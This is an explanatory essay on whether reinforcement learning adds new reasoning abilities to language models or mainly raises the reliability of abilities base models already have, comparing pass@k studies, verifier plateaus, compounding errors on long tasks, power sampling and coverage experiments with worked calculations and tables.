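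Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and a reward model achieved almost none of the gains they saw with a perfect verifier. Most practical verifiers fall between these extremes, and a short calculation shows where they stop helping.

Suppose a model tries a problem again and again until a verifier passes an answer. The verifier passes every right answer, but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If each attempt is right with probability p, then

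chance that the passed answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but not that the passed answer will be right. The formula therefore gives a plateau:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Verifier passes 1% of wrong answers | Verifier passes 0.1% of wrong answers | Perfect verifier |
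|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

With the weaker verifier, a model that is right once in 100 attempts can't get past 50%, and an answer passes after about 50 attempts on average. If RL raises the model's success rate to 10%, the plateau rises to 92%. So RL can raise a plateau by making right answers more frequent, even if the model could already produce them all. Without RL, a verifier that accepts a tenth as many wrong answers would raise the plateau almost as much. With a perfect verifier, RL changes only the number of attempts needed.

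The calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. They may not be, since a program with a bug that the tests don't cover will pass every time. On the other hand, if right answers agree while wrong ones vary, a vote among the answers that pass will do better than calculated.

RL also needs a verifier, but only during training. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers they know, which makes it more reliable on problems that nobody can check. Repeated attempts lack this advantage because they require checking answers to the user's own problem. This is a strong reason to doubt that more inference compute can replace RL, provided that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to those that can't be checked.

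How far they carry over is uncertain. Ord argues in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, that RL improves only abilities that have verifiable rewards and that companies care enough about to train heavily. He adds that benchmark progress has therefore become a poorer guide to how good models are at everything else. Where nothing can check an answer in training or in use, neither RL of this kind nor repeated sampling can help much.

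### When the model can't use a longer chain of thought

Longer reasoning needs no outside verifier, but it does require the model to notice its own mistakes. A simple invented model shows why. At each step, a sound line of reasoning goes wrong with probability e, and the model notices and repairs a faulty one with probability r. Over many steps, the chance that the reasoning is sound approaches

r / (r + e)

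If e is 5% and r is only 1%, the long-run chance that the reasoning is sound is 17%. Reasoning that starts out sound has about a 20% chance of being sound after 50 steps, and more steps then make almost no difference. If RL raises r to 20% and leaves e unchanged, the long-run chance becomes 80%. The model with more RL makes mistakes as often as the first but recovers from them more often, so more thinking helps it whenever it starts from a mistake.

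This would explain how RL could "unlock" long reasoning, as Ord puts it, and might also explain why some agents get worse as their working record grows. Real reasoning is more complicated, since the chance of repairing a mistake surely varies with the kind of mistake and how much of the later work depends on it.

Longer reasoning is also limited by the context window, the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that is 1 million tokens. Ord guesses that the gains from longer reasoning would grow somewhat more slowly once the reasoning outgrew the window and software began to summarise it. With many rounds of summarising, a swarm of agents might become competitive with one long run. But if ten agents each produced 900,000 tokens of reasoning, none could fit the others' full work in its context window.

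In late 2025, most chains of reasoning ran to 20,000 to 50,000 tokens, although some models could accept a million. Another reader of Ord's essay thought that pretraining alone doesn't teach a model to work well over such lengths, but that RL might. That would explain why the critic's prediction about the next three orders of magnitude might hold, though it was a conjecture at the time.

### Twenty steps in a row

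Errors also compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the probability becomes 0.95^20, or about 36%. Less than doubling the success rate at each step makes the model about 376,000 times more likely to complete the whole task.

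Repeated attempts hardly narrow this gap. With a hundred attempts, the weaker model has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding at least once. To match a single attempt by the stronger model, it would need about 465,000 attempts and a verifier to identify a correct one.

Nobody has established how much RL it takes to raise a model's success rate from 50% to 95% per step, so the example doesn't refute Ord's exchange rate. But it does show that the rate must vary with task length, because the same improvement makes success on a five-step task only 25 times more likely. A rate measured on competition problems may therefore greatly understate what RL is worth on long projects.

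This changes if the model can check each step before going on. At 50% per step, it needs two tries per step on average, so 20 steps take about 40 tries. A budget of 60 tries would be enough more than 99% of the time. The table shows the average number of steps the two models attempt before they finish, depending on how often a perfect check is available. If a check fails, the model returns to the previous check and repeats the steps after it.

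| Check available | Steps attempted at 50% per step | Steps attempted at 95% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 40 | 21 | 1.9 |
| After every 5 steps | 640 | 26 | 25 |
| After every 10 steps | 20,480 | 33 | about 610 |
| Only at the end | about 21 million | 56 | about 376,000 |

The distance between checks therefore matters much more than the length of the task. A programmer who can run tests after each small change is near the top of the table, where substituting extra inference for RL takes little compute. Someone planning a study whose flaws will appear only in the final data is near the bottom, where extra inference is not a practical substitute.

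Even in the top row, the weaker model catches up only because the checks are perfect. Suppose instead that a check after every step passes all right steps and 5% of wrong ones. The weaker model's accepted steps are then right about 95% of the time, so it completes all 20 steps correctly in 38% of cases. With the same check, the stronger model's accepted steps are right 99.7% of the time, and it completes the whole task correctly in 95% of cases. Extra tries at each step don't raise either model's success rate, and starting over would help only if the finished work were also checked. These success rates are plateaus in the critic's sense, and RL has raised the plateau from 38% to 95%.

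The example assumes that all steps are equally hard and fail independently. Ord has proposed a similar model of long tasks, in which the chance of failure stays constant over time. He regards it as a first approximation and expects better models to replace it. He also describes an alternative in which a task is a series of challenges of varying difficulty, and the hardest may decide the outcome.

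In that case, with nineteen steps that each succeed 99% of the time and one that succeeds 1% of the time, a single attempt at the whole task succeeds about 0.8% of the time. Making the nineteen easy steps perfect would raise this only to 1%, so a large improvement depends on whether RL can improve the hard step. With 16 attempts at that step, as in DeepSeek's training groups, at least one would succeed about 15% of the time, giving RL a success to reinforce. If the model got the step right only once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 1 group in 600 would contain a success.

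## The case that RL only makes existing abilities more reliable

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested whether RL-trained models can solve any problems that their base models can't. They gave each model up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem and compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models scored far higher with one attempt, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The researchers concluded that RL had made right answers more frequent without adding new ones.

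If that is correct, RL lets a model solve in one attempt problems that the base model needs many attempts to solve, and more inference compute could replace RL wherever a program can check the answers.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. This method, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. The six benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results started almost 30 points above their base models but fell behind as k increased.

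The same crossing appeared in visual mathematics and in programming, including with DeepCoder-14B. DeepCoder's starting model had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, so the crossing doesn't depend on starting from a raw base model.

The crossing is less uniform than the summary suggests. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on the 500 competition problems in MATH500.

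| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained and base models score within about a point of each other at 256 attempts. The researchers also tried five other RL algorithms, and on MATH500 all six trained models scored slightly above the base model. The clear loss of coverage came with longer training. By step 450, the model had seen each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and its accuracy was 42.5% on those problems and 28.3% on unseen ones. Some of the loss may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems.

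Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME 2024 problems a 7B base model and its RL-trained version solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

On two AIME problems, the base model gave the RL-trained model's answers about the same average probability per token as its own more likely answers. But a few decisive tokens can be very unlikely and barely change the average over a long answer. If five tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the average changes by only 2%, while the whole answer becomes about 300 million times less likely.

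Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, gave a different result. A 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored higher than its base model at every k. So pass@k can detect new abilities, and the 7B model was able to gain them. But R1 had itself gone through a large RL run, and the comparison doesn't show whether the new abilities came from that run or from R1's much larger base model.

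### Two later tests

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, repeated the comparison on Qwen3-14B with 30 mathematics problems. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems solved to 19. That difference is far too small to establish a decline. The stronger evidence is that the RL-trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had missed. Verma cancelled a longer RL run because of this result, but grants that longer and more varied training might do better.

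A larger test comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They drew 512 answers from each model to each of 120 AIME problems. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

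With a perfect verifier, the base model solves slightly more problems in four attempts than the RL-trained model does in one. The RL-trained model's answers are about 6,500 tokens long, twice the base model's 3,250, so the base model needs only about twice as many tokens to match a single RL-trained attempt. The base model also overtakes the RL-trained model sooner when they are compared at equal token counts instead of equal numbers of attempts. With about 416,000 tokens per problem, the base model gets 128 attempts and solves 52.5% of problems, while the RL-trained model gets 64 and solves 51.9%.

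Without a verifier, however, a majority vote over 16 base-model answers was right on only 16.7% of the problems, still below the 19.3% that the RL-trained model scored with single answers in the same run.

### Why RL might stay within the base model's range

RL of this kind can strengthen only what the model already produces, because a problem on which every attempt fails provides no training signal.

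Training can also make fewer attempts at each problem than testing does. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 460 steps on a collection of about 17,000 problems. Each step used 128 problems, with 8 attempts at each, so each problem came up three or four times on average and got about 28 attempts in all. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has less than a 3% chance of solving it in 28 attempts, compared with a 23% chance of solving an equally hard problem in a test with 256 attempts.

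This doesn't make the base model's range a strict limit. Practice on easier problems may raise the model's success rate on a hard one until it begins to earn rewards there, and in some experiments RL has raised coverage. When Yue and colleagues increased the attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, coverage at high k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

RL reduces variety for a related reason. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X in 10% of attempts and by method Y in 1%. Both earn the same reward, but X appears ten times as often during training, so it is strengthened about ten times as fast. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so Y eventually becomes less likely, even though it works. The trained model then does worse than the base model on another problem that only Y can solve.

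A two-problem example shows how this makes the curves cross. The base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and the other in 2%. RL raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 40%, but pass@100 falls from 93% to 55%.

More random sampling only partly restores the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised an RL-trained model's temperature, which makes less likely tokens more frequent, until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

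### Lucky answers

A model can also raise its pass@k score by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right answer, and 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance. A model that can narrow the range without solving the problem will have better odds.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used an 8B model to judge the reasoning and checked the reliability of its judgments by hand. On this measure, a 32B model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

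They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let a be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, b the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With large groups, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a is 90%, b is 10% and p is 20%, sound attempts get about +1.5 on average and unsound ones about −0.4. Training thus favours sound reasoning without ever inspecting it, as long as a exceeds b and the group contains both successes and failures. The second condition is the zero-signal problem again: the theorem explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, but not how it first appears.

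Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They read the reasoning behind each model's right answers to the 25 hardest school-arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's. On the AIME, they removed the 12 of 30 problems whose answers a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves looked much the same. The programming results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

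Guessing therefore probably explains part of the crossing on the AIME, but it can't easily explain the crossing in code. Wen and colleagues' measure also has a weakness at large k, where a problem can count as solved because of a single mistake by the judge. Such mistakes should mostly help the model with more lucky answers. But the judge may also put the base model at a disadvantage if it rejects sound but untidy reasoning.

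### RL-level answers without RL

The most direct evidence that inference can replace RL comes from Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They used neither training nor a verifier, only the base model's own probabilities. If RL mainly concentrates a model on answers it already finds likely, they reasoned, a sampling method should be able to do the same. Their target is the "power distribution":

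new probability of a text ∝ (base model's probability of the text)^α

With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, while the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete texts. Suppose one opening leads to a single continuation with a total probability of 40%, and another leads to three continuations of 20% each. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by 0.4² and 0.6², so the second is more likely. The power distribution weights them by 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², so the first is more likely, and it leads to the most likely complete text.

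Nobody can list all possible texts to calculate these probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm, which makes repeated random changes and decides each time whether to keep them:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the base model finds each version, corrected for how likely the rewriting was to produce it.
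4. After ten such rounds, the model adds the next block.

This takes about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as writing the answer once, where T is the answer's length in tokens, B is the number of tokens per block, and N is the number of rounds per block. At Karan and Du's average answer length of 679 tokens, the factor is 8.84. It grows with length, so the same settings would take about 390 times as many tokens for a 30,000-token answer. Karan and Du estimate that their method uses roughly as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over a dataset of the same size, although the extra sampling has to be repeated for every question.

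| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
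| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On GPQA Diamond, power sampling scored within 4 points of GRPO for all three models. Its samples were also more varied, with a higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH500 for every k above 1.

These scores are striking for a method that involves no training, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, GRPO gained 29 points over the base model, and lowering the temperature alone gained 19 of those points without extra compute. Karan and Du's GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so HumanEval measured how well that training carried over to programming. RL barely improved Phi-3.5-mini at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

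Several papers make the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel and reports scores at least as good in 13 of 16 comparisons, at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) looks ahead by sampling possible continuations, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval score from 62.2% to 75.6%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves compute by rewriting only near points where the model is uncertain.

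These methods may not work for the reason given. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers don't reach the power distribution at realistic budgets. In one run of the parallel method, the 64 partial answers had the statistical value of only about 8 after 64 tokens. A simple rule of regularly keeping and copying the most likely partial answers reproduced most of the gains, while training a model to match the power distribution closely gave inconsistent gains. The base model's probabilities evidently help in choosing answers, but the gains may come entirely from that selection rather than from sampling the power distribution.

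### Where better sampling falls short

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling against stronger RL and on harder problems, allowing up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL on MATH500 in three pairs of models, but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. Qwen3-8B scored 16.7% on the 2024 AIME problems with power sampling, 20.0% with ordinary sampling and 26.7% after RL.

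The results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline, ordinary sampling, already used a fairly low temperature. But Karan and Du's two Qwen models still recovered 61% and 70% of the gain on MATH500 when measured from their own low-temperature scores. Longer answers also seem to cause problems. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is often very probable, so a method that looks for probable text may produce it.

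Power sampling also combines poorly with voting, the obvious way to spend still more inference compute. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that it lowered the accuracy of majority votes in 7 of 9 settings, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of producing each of three lines of reasoning that reach the right answer, and a 30% chance of producing one that reaches a wrong answer. The right answer wins an ordinary vote by 60% to 30%. Power sampling with α = 4 raises the wrong answer's probability to 63%, so the wrong answer wins. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) avoids this by sharpening the probabilities of final answers instead of complete texts, and reports better scores than standard power sampling.

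Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the base model needs little help to nearly match the RL-trained model. They generated answers with the base model but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. The RL-trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from RL.

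Simple imitation recovered much less. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" after formulas according to a fixed rule lowered it to 4.5%. The base model's uncertainty predicts fairly well where the two models will differ most, but not which token to choose there.

This supports the view that RL mostly redirects abilities the base model already has. But it also counts against replacing RL with inference compute, because none of the methods that used only the base model found enough of the right choices. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model alone. So an RL-trained model's coverage can understate the value of what it has learned.

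### From small models to a frontier run

All of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short RL runs. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, which produced about 460,000 graded answers, less than a tenth as many as in R1-Zero's training. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result, and suggest that a model might learn more from RL in which it acts, sees what happens and tries again than from RL on single answers.

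If a developer compared early and late snapshots of a frontier run on tasks with reliable tests, and the early snapshot again overtook the late one when both were given many attempts, it would show that the later RL had made the model solve problems more reliably and with less inference compute, but that the early snapshot could already solve them. This conclusion would not extend to tasks without a verifier, where the RL-trained model's higher success rate may be the only practical way to get a right answer.

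Errors compound on long tasks, so a test with 1,024 attempts could end before the base model overtakes the RL-trained one. If a base model would complete a month-long software project once in a million attempts, for example, it might overtake the RL-trained model only after several million. RL would then only have made an existing ability more reliable, but using the base model instead would be too expensive.

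## Experiments on whether RL adds problems that repeated attempts miss

Yue and colleagues mainly compared total coverage, which can fall even when RL enables a model to solve new problems, if the model stops solving a larger number of others. Suppose a base model solves 80 of 100 problems with repeated attempts. If the RL-trained model solves 5 that the base model missed but fails on 12 that it solved, coverage falls to 73. Some later studies therefore followed individual problems through training, and others looked for tasks on which total coverage rises.

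### What a run of failures shows

These studies count a problem as out of the base model's reach if the model fails all of a fixed number of attempts at it. For each number of attempts, the table gives the success rate per attempt at which a model would fail them all 5% of the time. The failures don't rule out lower rates, which would produce the same result more often.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate the model could still have |
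|---|---|
| 16 | 17%, or 1 in 6 |
| 64 | 4.6%, or 1 in 22 |
| 256 | 1.2%, or 1 in 86 |
| 1,024 | 0.29%, or 1 in 342 |

Chance alone can also make a problem look newly solved or lost. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 54% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If researchers test the same model twice on many such problems, about a quarter will look newly solved in the second test, and another quarter will look lost. The number of newly solved problems after RL therefore means little until researchers compare it with the number from a second test of the base model.

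### Problems gained and lost during training

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set. The run went through the set 20 times, with 8 attempts at each problem per pass. They then gave the base model and several snapshots from the run 256 attempts at each of 976 other problems, from AIME 2025, OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and MinervaMath (university-level problems).

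The base model solved 711 of these problems and missed 265. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of the 265. By the end of the run, it solved only 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711, a net loss of 114 problems.

To judge how much of this was luck, Chen and colleagues assumed that RL had not changed the model's success rate on a problem. Under that assumption, a single correct answer has a 50% chance of coming from the trained model rather than the base model, while five correct answers have only a 3% chance of all coming from the trained model. Of the 38 problems gained, 17 had at least two correct answers and 3 had at least five. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since the base model had answered 32 of the lost problems correctly at least five times.

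Judging by the base model's scores, luck could explain most of the final gains. Doubling its attempts from 128 to 256 added about 38 solved problems across the three benchmarks, although these scores come from a more lenient marking rule. If the next doubling added nearly as many, another 256 attempts by the base model would solve about as many of the 265 problems as the fully trained model did. The 70 problems solved after two passes are harder to attribute to luck, so the results from early in the run are better evidence that RL adds problems.

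Chen and colleagues blame the later losses on "overtraining". If a model solves a training problem on one attempt in 8, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem therefore can't add to coverage, but it still makes the model favour the solutions it already finds most often. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average accuracy on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

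Chen and colleagues trained a version of the model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO gets no signal from such problems, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average. Training then made all 8 wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers. Some of these problems were already within reach, however. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts fails 8 times in a row about two thirds of the time.

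A refined version of the method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks in the study, while ordinary GRPO fell below the base model on all four. The only clear gain was on AIME 2025, where the number of problems solved rose from 16 to 19. On the other three benchmarks, the refined method was within half a point of the base model, so it mainly prevented losses. All these figures come from one 7B model and a single run of each method.

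### Longer training and a larger model

More training doesn't always reduce coverage. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other checkable tasks. They reported that coverage grew, even on some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern, with large gains generally appearing where the starting model solves few problems.

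Together with the overtraining study, this suggests that repeating the same problems does more damage than long training itself. But ProRL combined a long run with a wide variety of tasks, so it can't show which mattered. Its starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the result doesn't describe RL on a raw base model.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, did start from a raw base model, and a far larger one, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active at a time. The first stage of training used RL alone, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. After 3,600 steps the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues conclude that RL first uncovers ways of reasoning that lay dormant after pretraining, and then makes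 the model use them more reliably.

The early rise counts against the view that RL can only narrow the range of problems a model solves, but it is less clear what RL had discovered. Part of the rise may come from the model learning to write out its reasoning step by step, which the base model rarely did. The developers also doubled the maximum answer length every 800 steps during this stage, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, and a model with more room to write can solve problems that it otherwise could not finish.

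The levelling off is just as hard to interpret. The first 2,800 steps used relatively easy problems, and once a model solves most of its training problems, few are left for it to learn from. A benchmark with few unsolved problems left would also produce a flat curve. Tang and colleagues treat the knowledge from pretraining as a limit that RL can't pass. A plateau in one run is weak evidence for that, because harder training problems might have started a second rise.

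### Help from a teacher

If RL gets no signal from problems that a model always fails, outside help might supply one. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this with a small amount of help from a teacher model. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model attempted every training problem up to 256 times, which showed which problems lay at the edge of its ability.
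2. The teacher supplied worked reasoning for 20 problems, and the model learned to imitate it. Ten were problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten were problems that it failed to solve in 256.
3. Ordinary GRPO then trained the model on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

The researchers ran three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had missed 538 problems, counting a problem once for each model that missed it. The trained models solved 226 of these and failed only 38 that the base models could solve.

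These gains are much larger than those in the overtraining study, but the base models' scores look suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and 23.3% with 256, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured 20% for Qwen3-8B with one attempt. Another of the five models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's long chains of thought, scored 0% with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. A tight limit on answer length, or trouble with the required answer format, would produce scores like these. If that was the cause, the training may partly have taught the models to finish within the limit or use the right format, rather than to solve harder mathematics.

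Plain RL lowered pass@256 slightly on average, but the results varied widely. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, it raised pass@256 in 7 and lowered it in 6. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, it raised the score from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than training with the teacher did. For a Llama model on MATH500, it lowered the score from 73.6% to 55.4%. So RL without a teacher sometimes increases the number of problems a model can solve within 256 attempts. The comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's effect, because Cai and colleagues also changed the choice of training problems.

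Even if the gains are real, they are partly due to information from outside the model. Tang and colleagues saw how much such information can help when they trained a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. It reached 71.2% on AIME 2024 with its own RL, and 86.2% when it instead imitated answers from the RL-trained trillion-parameter model.

### More attempts or more rounds of search

An agent can use more inference compute by making more separate attempts or by taking more rounds of interaction within each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure that varies both, pass@(k,T), which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use a tool up to T times. Researchers estimate it the same way as pass@k, with a separate set of attempts for each value of T.

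More attempts can't always make up for fewer rounds. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. With only one round (T = 1), it can't make the second search, however many times it starts again, so it has to know or guess the rest.

Zhai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. They trained one copy with RL on 200 questions and another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Half the questions needed two independent searches, and the other half needed a second search that depended on the first. They then tested each model on 100 new questions of each kind, with 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt. As a control, they added 100 mathematics problems without the search tool.

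| Test set | Base model solves | RL model solves | Gained by RL | Lost by RL | Imitation model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

On the dependent questions, the curves cross the opposite way from those of Yue and colleagues. The base model is slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% to 33.5%, but the RL-trained model overtakes it at about four attempts, and its lead is widest at 64. Imitation gained 3 dependent questions and lost 7. It also made the model's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation model produced about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL-trained one.

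Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do when one search depends on another, but their counts are too small to establish this. If RL had no effect, each of the six dependent questions that changed status would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. Six problems also changed status on the mathematics control, where the training should have made little difference. Another RL version, trained with a small bonus for finding new paragraphs, gained 4 dependent questions and lost 3.

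The comparison between RL and imitation training provides stronger evidence. The RL-trained model could solve nine dependent questions that the imitation model could not, and the imitation model could solve one that the RL-trained model could not. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This suggests that RL preserved or added abilities that imitation did not, but it doesn't show that RL went beyond the base model.

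The results also don't show that the gain comes from handling searches that depend on each other, since RL also gained 5 questions and lost 1 among those with independent searches. The base and RL-trained models both stopped improving much after two rounds, so RL did not teach the agent to use longer chains of searches. The reward required an exact match with the answer key, so some of the gain may come from learning to phrase answers as the key does.

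Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to reweighting, in which RL makes the base model use its more successful existing strategies more often. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of expansion, which requires that the base model could not solve the problem in any number of attempts. Failing 64 times does not establish this, because the base model might still solve the question once in 22 tries.

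### Where coverage rises and where it falls

Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, and a Gemma model already tuned to follow instructions, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. A mathematics problem came up only about twice in a run, so heavy repetition can't explain any losses.

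The table gives pass@1024.

| Benchmark | Qwen base | Qwen, maths RL | Qwen, maths and code RL | Gemma before RL | Gemma, maths RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
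| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Coverage in mathematics fell in seven of the nine comparisons, although the AIME differences are one to four problems out of 30. GPQA questions are multiple choice, so a model that varies its answers will eventually guess the right one. The base model's 100% is therefore weak evidence of ability. The lower score after RL is still informative, because the maths-trained Qwen model never chose the right option in 1,024 attempts on five of the 198 questions.

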